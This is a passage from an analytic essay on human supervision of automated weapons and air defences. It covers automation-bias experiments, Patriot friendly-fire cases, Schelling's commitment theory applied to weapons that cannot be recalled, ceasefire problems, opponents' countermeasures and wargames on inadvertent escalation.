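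The ship fired within about a minute, between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25, according to the same article in Air Force Times, the strike group's legal officer saw friendly markings on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread in the minutes that followed, but nobody gave an order. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that a Houthi attack with drones and missiles had come earlier than the crew expected and put them under more stress.

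Two incidents in 2026 are weaker parallels because fighter aircraft apparently fired the missiles. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Early reports blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites later reports that point to a Kuwaiti fighter. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that the military called this "incorrect targeting". These cases suggest that people misidentify aircraft even without an automatic mode, so a supervisor's judgement is an imperfect standard for assessing software.

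### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley's team concluded that the Patriot crews had shown automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. This bias can make people miss a problem that the machine does not report, or follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges were correct.

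These students had the information they needed to catch the error, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mostly did not. The experiment therefore suggests that better displays alone might not have saved the aircraft. But the students were novices with nothing at stake, and trained crews might do better.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to a system could leave operators more trusting than no introduction, though Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone and only compared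 people who already differed in what they knew.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues report two experiments in which participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot gave random recommendations, after which participants could change their decisions. They reversed their choice in most of the cases where the robot disagreed. About 70% of their initial choices were right, but only about half of their final ones were.

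Some deference made sense, because the participants had reason to doubt their own memory and nobody had told them that the robot was guessing. A supervisor with unclear video and an unfamiliar program is in a similar position, so having time to intervene is not enough. Suppose the supervisor of twelve drones can intervene in time for 52% of wrong attacks, as in the example above, and rejects the software's choice in 35% of those, as Skitka's students did with wrong advice. The veto would then stop only 18% of the wrong attacks. The figure for a trained crew could be much higher, but a force would have to measure it.

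### Whether a force can make the veto real

This evidence suggests that a human veto often exists in name only. Bode argues that air-defence systems keep a person in or on the loop, but that complexity, speed and poor awareness of the situation reduce what that person can do. Decades of designing and using such systems have led states to accept this reduced role as normal. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that people are "very poor" at the monitoring that supervision requires.

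If a supervisor cannot intervene in time, control depends more on limits set before activation. The Tornado case supports this. The British inquiry thought the target profile should have been much narrower and based on Iraq's known weapons, which might have excluded the Tornado without anyone having to notice the error. The Defense Science Board similarly called for safe corridors through which aircraft could return. But on Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, a narrower profile might not have helped, because interference had created a false missile track that could have fitted it.

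The other conclusion is that armed forces failed to give supervisors the training and tools they needed to intervene in time. The Army's own board criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

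There is less direct evidence that such changes work. Hawley's team gave soldiers from one Patriot unit intensive practice with expert instructors and reported positive results, but the Army bought more training equipment and largely ignored the new way of teaching. Puscas writes that displays explaining an AI system's reasoning can help operators judge when to trust it, but also give them more to take in. The evidence on workload is stronger because Cummings and Guerlain measured the decline directly. A force can also reduce the number of weapons per person without waiting for better software.

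Hawley's views moved towards the first conclusion. In 2011, Hawley described the problem mainly as a lack of expertise that the Army could fix. By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of supervision, but still supported automatic operation against large missile attacks, which would overwhelm human operators.

The time available probably matters more than either side's general view of human ability. A supervisor who has two minutes to deal with a few drones can veto effectively, given practice and a clear picture of the situation. With ten seconds, even a good crew can do little more than check one or two facts, so the commander's earlier choice of mode and target profile largely determines the outcome. A force can require approval for every shot, as the Air Force did after the second Patriot loss, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive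 too quickly for that. The rule "took Patriot out of the fight", but it led to no deaths because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

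## How the ability to stop affects threats, bargaining and ceasefires

A threat may be easier to believe if the side making it cannot stop the weapons that would carry it out. But an opponent already under attack has little reason to give in unless that side can stop the weapons.

### Giving up the power to turn back

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, discusses threats that a country would rather not carry out. If war would hurt the country making the threat, its opponent may expect it to back down. Schelling's remedy was for the country to remove its own option of backing down. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an attacker has to plan for a fight.

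This gives the attacker what accident law calls the "last clear chance", the position of whoever can still avoid a collision when the other party no longer can. Schelling argued that if neither side wants a collision, leaving that chance to the opponent is often an advantage. A minefield leaves it to the intruder, because the mines explode under an intruder even if the people who laid them have changed their minds.

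Suppose a country has activated weapons along its border. A neighbour would gain 40 by sending troops in, but the weapons would do 100 in damage if they fired. If the owner can stop the weapons, it might do so, since an attack could start a war. If the neighbour puts the chance that the owner will let them fire at 0.3, it expects to lose 30 (0.3 × 100). It therefore expects a net gain of 10 and enters. If nobody can stop the weapons, the neighbour would lose 100 to gain 40, so it stays out.

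The neighbour stays out whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.4. The owner could raise that estimate by removing the stop, but also by building a reputation for letting its weapons fire or leaving the decision to a local commander known for boldness. Removing the stop does not deter the neighbour if the weapons miss too many intruders. If they detect only 35%, the neighbour enters even though nobody can call the weapons off.

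### Why giving in has to end the attack

A threat also has to offer the opponent a way to avoid the harm. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* argues that the harm must visibly depend on what the victim does. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. At the border, the weapons mostly provide this assurance because they cannot hit troops who stay outside the strip. The assurance fails if a weapon miscalculates its position and searches the wrong side of the border.

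Assurance is harder to give when a country wants to make an opponent do something, such as leave a town. Schelling called this "compellence". The country usually has to start hurting the opponent and continue until the opponent complies. Schelling therefore argued that the country must be able to stop or reverse the action when the opponent complies, "or else there is no inducement".

For example, a country launches searching weapons in a strike that will last ten hours and do 10 units of damage an hour, or 100 in all. It wants the opponent to withdraw from a town, which would be as bad for the opponent as 40 units of damage. After two hours, 80 units of damage are still to come.

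| Type of strike, two hours in | Further loss if the opponent yields | Further loss if it holds out |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can stop it at once | 40 | 80 |
| Nobody can stop it | 120 | 80 |
| Hourly waves that nobody can stop after launch; the third has just left | 50 | 80 |

Once a strike that nobody can stop has been launched, an opponent that yields loses the town and still suffers the remaining damage, so it does better to hold out. It might have yielded before the launch, when giving up the town, worth 40, would have prevented damage of 100. The threat of an unstoppable strike can therefore work as an ultimatum before launch, but it gives the opponent no reason to yield afterward.

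A stop that sometimes fails may still be enough to persuade an opponent to yield. Let r be the chance that the attack ends if the opponent yields. Yielding then prevents r × 80 units of damage on average, but the opponent gives up 40, so it gains only if r is above 0.5. The value of r depends on the owner's intentions as well as its equipment. If 80% of stop orders get through, but the opponent thinks there is only a 60% chance that the owner will send one, r is 0.48 and the opponent holds out. The required r rises during the strike because less damage is left to prevent. It is two thirds after four hours. After six hours only 40 units of damage remain, so the opponent gains nothing by yielding even if the attack is certain to end.

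The hourly waves in the table substitute for a recall link. Nobody can call back a wave, but people decide each hour whether to launch another, so at most 10 units of damage are beyond their control. Short missions may therefore be as useful as a recall link to a country that wants to bargain during a strike.

The owner may also need to be able to resume the attack. Withdrawing from a town takes days, and Schelling noted that when compliance takes time, the country making the threat must be able to resume it, unless it holds some pledge or hostage instead. A recall order that tells weapons to wait lets the owner resume for as long as their fuel lasts. An owner that deactivates its weapons needs more weapons in reserve.

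There is some evidence from outside warfare that people refuse to pay when they doubt that paying will help. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on why coercion fails, describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which hackers locked files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to release them. A week later only 300 victims had paid, and the hackers made little effort to restore anyone's files. NotPetya, a virus that struck Ukraine the next month, was closer to a weapon that cannot be stopped, since analysts concluded that its code contained no key to unlock the files. It also earned very little. Some victims probably had copies of their files, so doubt about the hackers may only partly explain the low payments.

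The book argues more broadly that targets of coercion look for signs that the coercer still controls whether the punishment happens. They may refuse a demand if the coercer's ally or a domestic faction could attack them anyway. A weapon that nobody can recall creates the same problem, even if the leader who launched it is sincere. But the book does not settle how tying one's hands affects an opponent's trust in one's assurances. The strike example is logically sound but is not evidence of how governments behave.

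### What cheap weapons do to threats

The best-known analysis of these weapons as tools of coercion is about their cost, and says almost nothing about recall. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, start from a standard model in which a state is willing to fight if

pv − c > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v is the value of what is in dispute and c is the cost of war. An opponent cannot observe v or c directly, and a state that is unwilling to fight gains if it can bluff successfully. States therefore try to prove their resolve by doing things that a bluffer would find too expensive. They may pay a cost immediately, for instance by mobilising troops, or arrange to pay one later if they back down, for instance by making a public promise.

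Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning something worth 50, so its expected gain, pv, is 40. If fighting with soldiers would bring losses of 60, its threat to fight is a bluff. If autonomous weapons reduce those losses to 15, it is willing to fight, and an opponent who knows this has reason to believe the threat. But if the opponent can respond with missile attacks on cities that add losses of 100, the state is again unwilling to fight, even if autonomous weapons reduce its other losses to zero.

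Sterbenz and Trager also distinguish between unequal and equal rivals. A strong state can credibly threaten a weak one just by moving autonomous weapons to the border, because everyone can see that it would lose little by using them. They expect strong states to make more threats over minor issues as a result. Between states that can badly damage each other, deployments that risk little are weak evidence of willingness to fight, so they expect leaders to keep using "tripwire" forces, small garrisons whose deaths would draw their country into the war.

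Cheap weapons also make it harder for the strong state to show how much it cares about a demand, because it risks so little by making one. Sterbenz and Trager think it will then rely more on its reputation for carrying out threats. This can make war more likely, because neither side wants to be seen giving way.

Amy Zegart argued in 2018 that armed drones make threats credible because fighting with them is cheap. But *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites work finding that inexpensive military operations, especially signals sent with aircraft, demonstrate little resolve. The two positions are compatible, because a low cost makes a state more likely to start an attack but reveals little about whether it will continue if the opponent hits back.

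The evidence for low losses comes from remotely piloted drones rather than autonomous weapons. Sterbenz and Trager cite 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot was hurt. Those strikes show what a state gains by taking the crew out of the aircraft, but not that it would gain anything more by giving up the ability to stop an attack.

If a strong state loses almost nothing by continuing a strike, a weak opponent may doubt its assurances that it will stop after getting what it first demanded. The ability to recall the weapons would not remove that doubt, because the opponent is unsure whether the state would want to stop.

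### Whether a missing stop commits anyone

The border example began with weapons that were already active. But a leader has to decide to activate them, and being unable to stop them later is a good reason not to. Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders want to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation and that militaries like full control of their weapons. Horowitz is writing mainly about nuclear forces, where this caution should be strongest, and leaders may worry less about a few drones. Even moderate reluctance, though, weakens the threat. If the neighbour thinks there is only a 35% chance that the unstoppable weapons are active, its expected loss from entering is only 35, so it enters. The owner would have done almost as well with weapons that it could stop.

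The neighbour also has to know about the commitment. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure that it could retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that such a system would not deter an attack if it were kept secret. Perimeter was less automatic than its nickname suggests. Accounts differ, but most say it passed launch authority to people lower down the chain of command if the General Staff did not respond.

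It is very hard to prove that a weapon's operator cannot stop it. A receiver can be tiny, and a few lines of software can make a weapon obey a secret order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect states to refuse to share the source code of automated nuclear systems, in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. The same reasoning applies to conventional weapons. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could infer from missing antennas that the Russian drones had no link, but they had wreckage to examine and could draw conclusions only about that group of drones.

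The owner does not need complete proof that nobody can stop the border weapons, however. If the neighbour knows that the weapons are active and gives a probability b to the claim that they cannot be stopped, it expects to lose 100b + 30(1 − b), which is more than 40 once b exceeds one seventh. The claim could therefore keep the neighbour out even if the neighbour thinks it is probably false. This makes bluffing attractive, as Schwartz and Horowitz warn about nuclear automation, and a neighbour that understands the incentive will discount the claim. If the neighbour also thinks there is only a 60% chance that the weapons are active, b has to exceed about one half.

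Proving that a stop exists is easier, because the owner can demonstrate it. The owner could let observers choose weapons at random from its stock, then launch them at a test range and order them back. If one weapon in ten had no working stop, a sample of 20 would miss the problem 12% of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss it 0.5% of the time. The test would not show whether the stop works under jamming or whether the owner would use it in a war. The owner might also have weapons that it left out of the stock it showed the observers.

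*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar loophole in promises about advanced AI. Under one proposal, automatic degradation, the United States would lose the use of some of its own systems or weapons if evidence showed it had broken a commitment. The United States could get around this by building new systems without the mechanism, although that would be expensive. Each side would also have an incentive to argue for tests it privately knew it could cheat.

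Successfully demonstrating that weapons can be recalled can weaken deterrence. A neighbour that has watched the owner recall its weapons may go back to thinking there is only a 0.3 chance that they will fire, and so cross the border. A country that wants to deter intruders and also bargain during a strike might therefore need different weapons for each purpose.

The strongest reason for an owner to keep the ability to stop its weapons is that they may attack by mistake. Suppose that without the border weapons there would be one intrusion a year, with a loss to the owner of 50, and that a mistaken attack on a patrol that had not crossed the border would mean a loss of 200, because the neighbour would retaliate. If the chance of such a mistake is 1% a month, the expected loss from mistakes is 24 a year, which is less than 50, so the weapons are worth having. At 5% a month it is 120, and they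 are not. The break-even point is about 2% a month. The owner bears this risk even in years when nobody would have tried to enter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter to make the same point about irrevocable commitments, which leave little chance to override an error or calm a crisis once triggered.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more effective. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

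Respondents then read a scenario in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version, Putin would order the launch; in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Members of the public read one version, and the politicians read both in random order.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO attacked | Willingness to attack anyway |
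|---|---|---|
| First public sample | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed attacking, against 11% without automation |
| Second public sample | Higher with automation | Somewhat lower, but not statistically significant |
| Members of Parliament | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Support for attacking about 9 points lower with automation |

The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, and preferred not to risk a catastrophe. The politicians may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was automated.

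Much of the effect came from making the threat explicit. In the first public sample, 35% thought a launch was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Among the politicians, an explicit threat that kept the launch under Putin's control increased opposition to attacking by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added another 0.18.

Respondents to the first survey read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might have an override. Its removal may not explain the weaker result in the second sample, because the politicians also read the version without it and still became less willing to attack.

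Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and do not recommend automation. They warn that the systems could malfunction or be hacked, and they want a binding agreement against automated nuclear launch. The first public sample also worried about malfunctions, rating a mistaken launch about 13 percentage points more likely with automation, although the politicians saw no clear difference.

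These results are only weak evidence about conventional weapons without a recall link. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on, which removed the hardest part of making such a threat believable. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed alliance is also unusually hard to believe when a person would have to carry it out, so automation can add more credibility to that threat than to one from a border drone that most people already expect to fire. A drone can also do only limited damage, so uncertainty about it should be less frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that automated conventional drones carry much smaller risks.

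The surveys also covered only the decision to cross a line, not whether people would give in during an attack that nobody could stop. The strike example suggests that automation would make people less willing to yield during such an attack. At most, the surveys apply to that situation by showing that some people, including some politicians, respond to a threat differently when a machine will carry it out.

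### Weapons that are still active after a ceasefire

A ceasefire depends on leaders who can make their own forces stop. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling noted that the United States wanted a Japanese government able to order soldiers on Pacific islands to surrender. A government cannot order a weapon to stop if the weapon has no receiver.

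Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon, but at 11:00 one side launched weapons that can search for targets for six hours. At 15:00 one of them destroys the other side's army truck. The other side cannot easily tell whether the weapon was launched before the ceasefire or in deliberate violation of it.

Whether the side that was hit should treat the strike as deliberate depends on how often leftover weapons cause strikes. In 1,000 such ceasefires, the side that launched the weapons might intend to cheat in 100. If half of the cheats strike that afternoon, there are 50 deliberate strikes. If leftover weapons cause a strike in 20% of the 900 honest cases, they add 180 unintended ones. Only 50 of the 230 strikes, or 22%, would be deliberate, so a side that resumed the war after every strike would usually be wrong.

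This uncertainty also helps a side that wants to cheat, because it can blame a deliberate violation on a weapon that nobody could recall. Schelling described how a country can test a commitment with a small trespass, call it accidental if it meets resistance, and go further if it does not. Violations of a truce can grow in this way without any single one seeming worth a war.

If both sides make sure that nearly all their weapons have shut down by noon, accidental strikes might fall from 20% of cases to 1%, or 9 in all. The total number of strikes would then fall from 230 to 59, and 85% of those would be deliberate. Claims that a strike was accidental would be much less convincing, so a side whose timer really had failed would have great difficulty persuading anyone. It would need a quick way to report the fault, preferably before the weapon hit something.

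If two sides want no weapons still searching when a ceasefire begins at noon, and their longest-running weapon searches for six hours, they must stop launching by 06:00, or earlier if they want a margin for timers that fail. Each side may be tempted to launch as much as it can just before that deadline. Mines that stay active for weeks do not fit such a schedule, so the sides would have to mark or clear them.

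If some weapons will still be active after a ceasefire begins, each side could give the other a list of how many there are, where they are searching and when they will stop. The other side could then keep its troops out of those areas and check any strike against the list. A strike outside the listed areas would look deliberate, or at least like a serious fault. But the list also reveals where a side has concentrated its weapons, and a side that planned to cheat could exaggerate its list to excuse later strikes. A mediator could limit what the list reveals by keeping the details confidential and releasing only the areas to avoid.

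Withdrawing troops and vehicles from those areas leaves the weapons with fewer targets but gives up ground. It does not protect civilians, who may start to drive home as soon as they hear about the ceasefire. The number of civilian vehicles in a search area could therefore rise while the last weapons are still searching.

If the weapons have receivers, their owner can order them to stop when a ceasefire begins, provided that the order gets through. The other side may have spent months learning to jam that link. Jamming protects its troops during the fighting, but once the ceasefire begins, it blocks the stop order and leaves the weapons searching for those troops. A ceasefire should therefore require both sides to switch off their jammers before the stop orders go out.

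## How opponents adapt and how clashes escalate

An opponent who knows a weapon's limits can plan around them. If a weapon searches one valley for two hours and attacks only transmitting radars, a radar crew can survive by leaving the valley or keeping its radar off for those two hours. Opponents can learn such limits from sales brochures, captured weapons or the first few attacks.

| Limit | How an opponent can respond | What the response costs |
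|---|---|---|
| Time | Hide until the fuel or timer runs out | Hidden forces do little while they wait |
| Area | Move out or stay away | Ground, roads or a good firing position |
| Target profile | Stop transmitting, change appearance or set out decoys | The use of the radar, or the price of the decoys |
| Number of attacks | Offer cheap targets until the ammunition is gone | The price of the targets |

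The shorter a weapon's time limit, the more easily an opponent can wait it out. A Harpy whose search area is 200 kilometres away can search for about one hour, so an attacker needs 24 of them to keep one overhead all day. Three Harpy NGs, each with nine hours of fuel, could do the same if they fly at the same speed. Longer searches make waiting harder, but they also increase the risk to civilians.

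Decoys work by matching a weapon's target profile and using up the limited number of attacks it can make. Suppose a crew sets out nine cheap transmitters around three real radars. A weapon that can attack only once and cannot tell the transmitters from the radars has a one in four chance of hitting a radar. The attacker can send more weapons or improve the profile, and the crew can then build better decoys.

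Other defences work against drones regardless of the limits set on them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) mentions nets, fences and trained hunting birds. Harvard's Belfer Center expects China's anti-aircraft guns, jammers and directed-energy weapons to make American autonomous weapons less effective in a war. An opponent can also destroy the launchers before anyone activates the weapons, which is the most dangerous response in a crisis.

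### Serbian radar crews in 1999

When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, its aircraft used an American anti-radar missile called HARM. Serbian radar crews responded by transmitting in short bursts. Zoltán Dani, whose battery shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft on 27 March, has said that his crew kept its radar on for no more than about 20 seconds at a time, then packed up and moved. A missile flying at 700 metres a second takes about 70 seconds to travel 50 kilometres. If the crew switches off the radar 20 seconds after launch, the missile loses the signal with 36 kilometres still to go.

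Benjamin Lambeth, in a 2001 history of the air war for the American research institute RAND, reports that NATO fired 743 HARMs but could confirm the destruction of only three of Serbia's roughly 25 mobile SA-6 missile batteries. These figures don't give a hit rate, because pilots fired many of the missiles pre-emptively, so that one would already be in the air if a crew switched on its radar. They also fired at older, fixed batteries, which suffered much more. And a count of confirmed losses can miss batteries that NATO damaged or destroyed but had no good evidence of hitting.

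Switching off their radars early helped the crews survive but made their missiles less effective. An SA-6 needs its radar to follow the aircraft until the missile hits, so a crew that switches off early usually wastes the shot. Lambeth counts more than 800 Serbian missiles fired, but NATO lost only two crewed aircraft in about 38,000 sorties. NATO largely succeeded in protecting its aircraft but failed to destroy the mobile batteries, so it had to keep sending jamming and anti-radar aircraft.

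A loitering munition such as the Harpy would have made short radar bursts less useful, because it can keep circling and wait for the next transmission, whereas a HARM that loses the signal has to come down within a minute or so. The crews would have had to stay silent for as long as they thought a Harpy might be overhead. An attacker who only wants the radars off while its bombers pass gains as much from that silence as from a hit.

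### Decoy aircraft in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the attacker, Azerbaijan, used decoys to expose Armenian air defences. It converted An-2s, slow biplanes of a 1947 design, to fly without a pilot towards Armenian positions. Crews who fired at them revealed their own locations, and Azerbaijani drones and loitering munitions could then attack the launchers. Some of the biplanes reportedly carried explosives, so the crews could not safely ignore them.

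The numbers are uncertain. Satellite pictures showed dozens of An-2s on an Azerbaijani airfield, and the open-source analysts at Oryx, who count only losses visible in photographs or video, found roughly a dozen wrecks. Azerbaijan said it had destroyed 12 short-range Osa missile launchers on the first day. But nobody has published how many launchers the biplanes exposed, and Azerbaijan's drones might have found many of them anyway, since the Armenian equipment was old and stood in fairly open country. The case is good evidence that decoys can draw fire, but we can infer little from it about how much they contributed to Azerbaijan's victory.

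People operated the Armenian launchers, but an automatic battery with the same target profile would have had the same problem. If its owner removed slow aircraft from the profile, an enemy who discovered this could load the next biplane with explosives.

### When waiting pays and when striking first pays

Some of these responses can calm a crisis. A crew that switches off its radar, or a tank unit that pulls back from a border strip, protects itself without harming anyone and can reverse the step later. Such responses work best when the opponent knows the weapon's limits and trusts them.

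Destroying launchers has the opposite effect, because it works only before the weapons have left. Suppose forty loitering munitions sit on four trucks. Before activation, an enemy can destroy all forty with a few missiles. Half an hour later, it faces forty weapons spread over a wide area. The enemy therefore has a reason to attack early, and the owner, expecting this, has a reason to launch first.

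Some illustrative figures show how strong the pressure to strike first can be. Suppose a country would lose 30 in a war that it started, 90 in a war that its enemy started, and nothing if both held back. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the average loss from waiting is 90p, so striking first looks better once p is above one third. Anything that reduces the damage from being attacked first raises that threshold. If the country would lose only 50 in a war that its enemy started, the threshold is 60%.

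The ability to recall weapons can reduce the damage. During the Cold War, American nuclear bombers could take off on a warning, fly towards the Soviet Union and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue, so the air force could protect them from a surprise attack without starting a war. A loitering munition that accepts an order to wait gives its owner a similar option. Without a recall link, the owner of those four trucks must either risk losing the weapons or launch an attack that cannot be called off. Launching recallable weapons is still dangerous, because an enemy that sees forty weapons take off cannot tell whether they have receivers.

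Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to increase the temptation to attack first because the attacker risks few of its own soldiers, the weapons can be cheap, and a swarm arriving from many directions is hard to stop. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), adds that a country may strike early because it fears losing too quickly to respond.

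These arguments are strongest when a first strike could destroy most of the other side's weapons. If a country hides thousands of small drones in ordinary vans, an enemy gains much less by attacking first. The same reasoning applies to nuclear forces. Horowitz expects countries confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer risks with AI, while those that fear losing their weapons may be more tempted by automation. Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to cases where both rivals have autonomous weapons.

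### How two automated forces can start a fight by mistake

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict widens without any side's leaders intending it. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms facing each other at close range during a crisis. The software on each side has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The timeline below extends their example to two navies, Blue and Red, with invented times.

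| Time after the glint | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off a Red drone, and Blue's software classifies the flash as a missile launch |
| 3 seconds | A Blue drone fires at the Red drone |
| 15 seconds | Red's software replies by firing at three Blue drones |
| 40 seconds | Blue's software fires at the ship that launched the Red drones |
| 70 seconds | A missile hits the ship and kills sailors |
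| 4 minutes | Duty officers on both sides reach their headquarters |
| 15 minutes | The two leaders receive their first briefings |

By the time the leaders hear about it, a misread glint has led to an attack on a crewed ship. Blue's log starts with a launch by Red, while Red's starts with a missile from Blue. Each leader may believe that the other side started it, and engineers could take days to find the glint in the sensor data.

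Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can fully test for such exchanges, because neither side can rehearse with the other's software. They point to a civilian case from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the programs' rules. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at about 0.998 times. Each rule was sensible enough alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% (1.27 × 0.998) each round.

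Automatic replies can multiply in the same way. If Blue fires a shots for every shot from Red, and Red fires b shots for every shot from Blue, each full exchange multiplies the firing by

a × b

Each side fires some average number of shots for each one it receives. The clash grows if the product of the two averages is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If both averages are 1.5, the product is 2.25, and a single mistaken shot leads to about 58 shots in the fifth exchange. If an exchange takes 20 seconds, that is 100 seconds after the mistake.

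If Blue alone cuts its replies to 0.5 shots, the product falls to 0.75 and the firing fades away, so one side can stop this kind of spiral by itself. But Blue then absorbs more hits than it returns, which a navy in a real attack may not be able to withstand.

Limits set before launch also help. If each side has 20 single-use weapons within range, their software can fire at most 40 shots before people send more weapons. A target profile that excludes crewed ships would probably help more, because in the timeline the attack on the ship turns a clash between machines into a crisis between governments.

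Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made the best-known version of the argument about speed. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he judges an autonomous weapon partly by the damage it could do before people regain control, which can be far greater when many weapons share the same flaw. He uses the term "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, for a conflict that automated forces escalate before anyone can intervene. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicted that competition for speed would eventually push people out of combat decisions, but thought this would take decades.

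Laird argues that, besides the problem of speed, software may misread a signal that a person would understand. If a country reduced its attacks to show that it wanted to talk, weapons programmed to use every tactical opportunity could respond by attacking harder. Laird also imagines NATO swarms attacking air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help expel a Russian invasion force. NATO would intend this as part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same radars and command networks. Moscow might think that NATO was preparing to disarm it and consider using nuclear weapons while it still could. This danger could arise without a malfunction, and a human pilot who bombed the same radars would also create it.

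Horowitz doubts that armed forces will build systems as reckless as those in many of these scenarios. Militaries test their weapons, want them to work and dislike losing control of them. Software that recognises a launch earlier could also give leaders more time to check whether it is real. Horowitz thinks both sides of the debate may be right at different times, with the greatest danger coming early, while people trust a new system more than they should.

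### Whether uncrewed weapons lower the stakes

Losing a machine is easier to accept than losing a person, an effect Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls "remote-controlled restraint" in *Wargame of Drones*. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, officers had to respond after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that no team proposed retaliatory strikes when the aircraft was a drone, and that every team chose to retaliate when it had a crew.

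A case from 2019 fits this pattern. On 20 June, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war, which is plausible but slightly too simple. President Trump said afterwards that American forces had been ready to hit three sites, and that he had called off the attack ten minutes before it was due to begin because an estimated 150 deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of a drone. The absence of a crew affected the decision, but only because the president still had time to call off the attack.

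The restraint may not reduce the overall danger, because drones also make leaders more willing to use force. Suppose a rivalry produces ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 6% chance of growing into a larger fight. That averages 0.6 larger fights a year. If drones cut the chance to 1%, the average falls to 0.3 if the number of incidents triples, but rises to 1 if it increases tenfold. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts that drones make conflict more frequent but finds that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider wars.

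The wargames tested what happens when someone shoots down a drone, but not when a drone kills someone by mistake. In the Blue and Red timeline, restraint might have worked for the first 40 seconds, while the sides were destroying only each other's machines, but that offers little reassurance once a missile has hit a ship with people on board.

### RAND's wargame and later games

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that Yuna Wong and colleagues ran to see whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous systems. Players could change how much their systems did without human approval, and some did so during the conflict to signal resolve.

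In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But the clash in the game also killed people, and the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". Wong said the machines escalated in ways that the people had not expected and could not manage.

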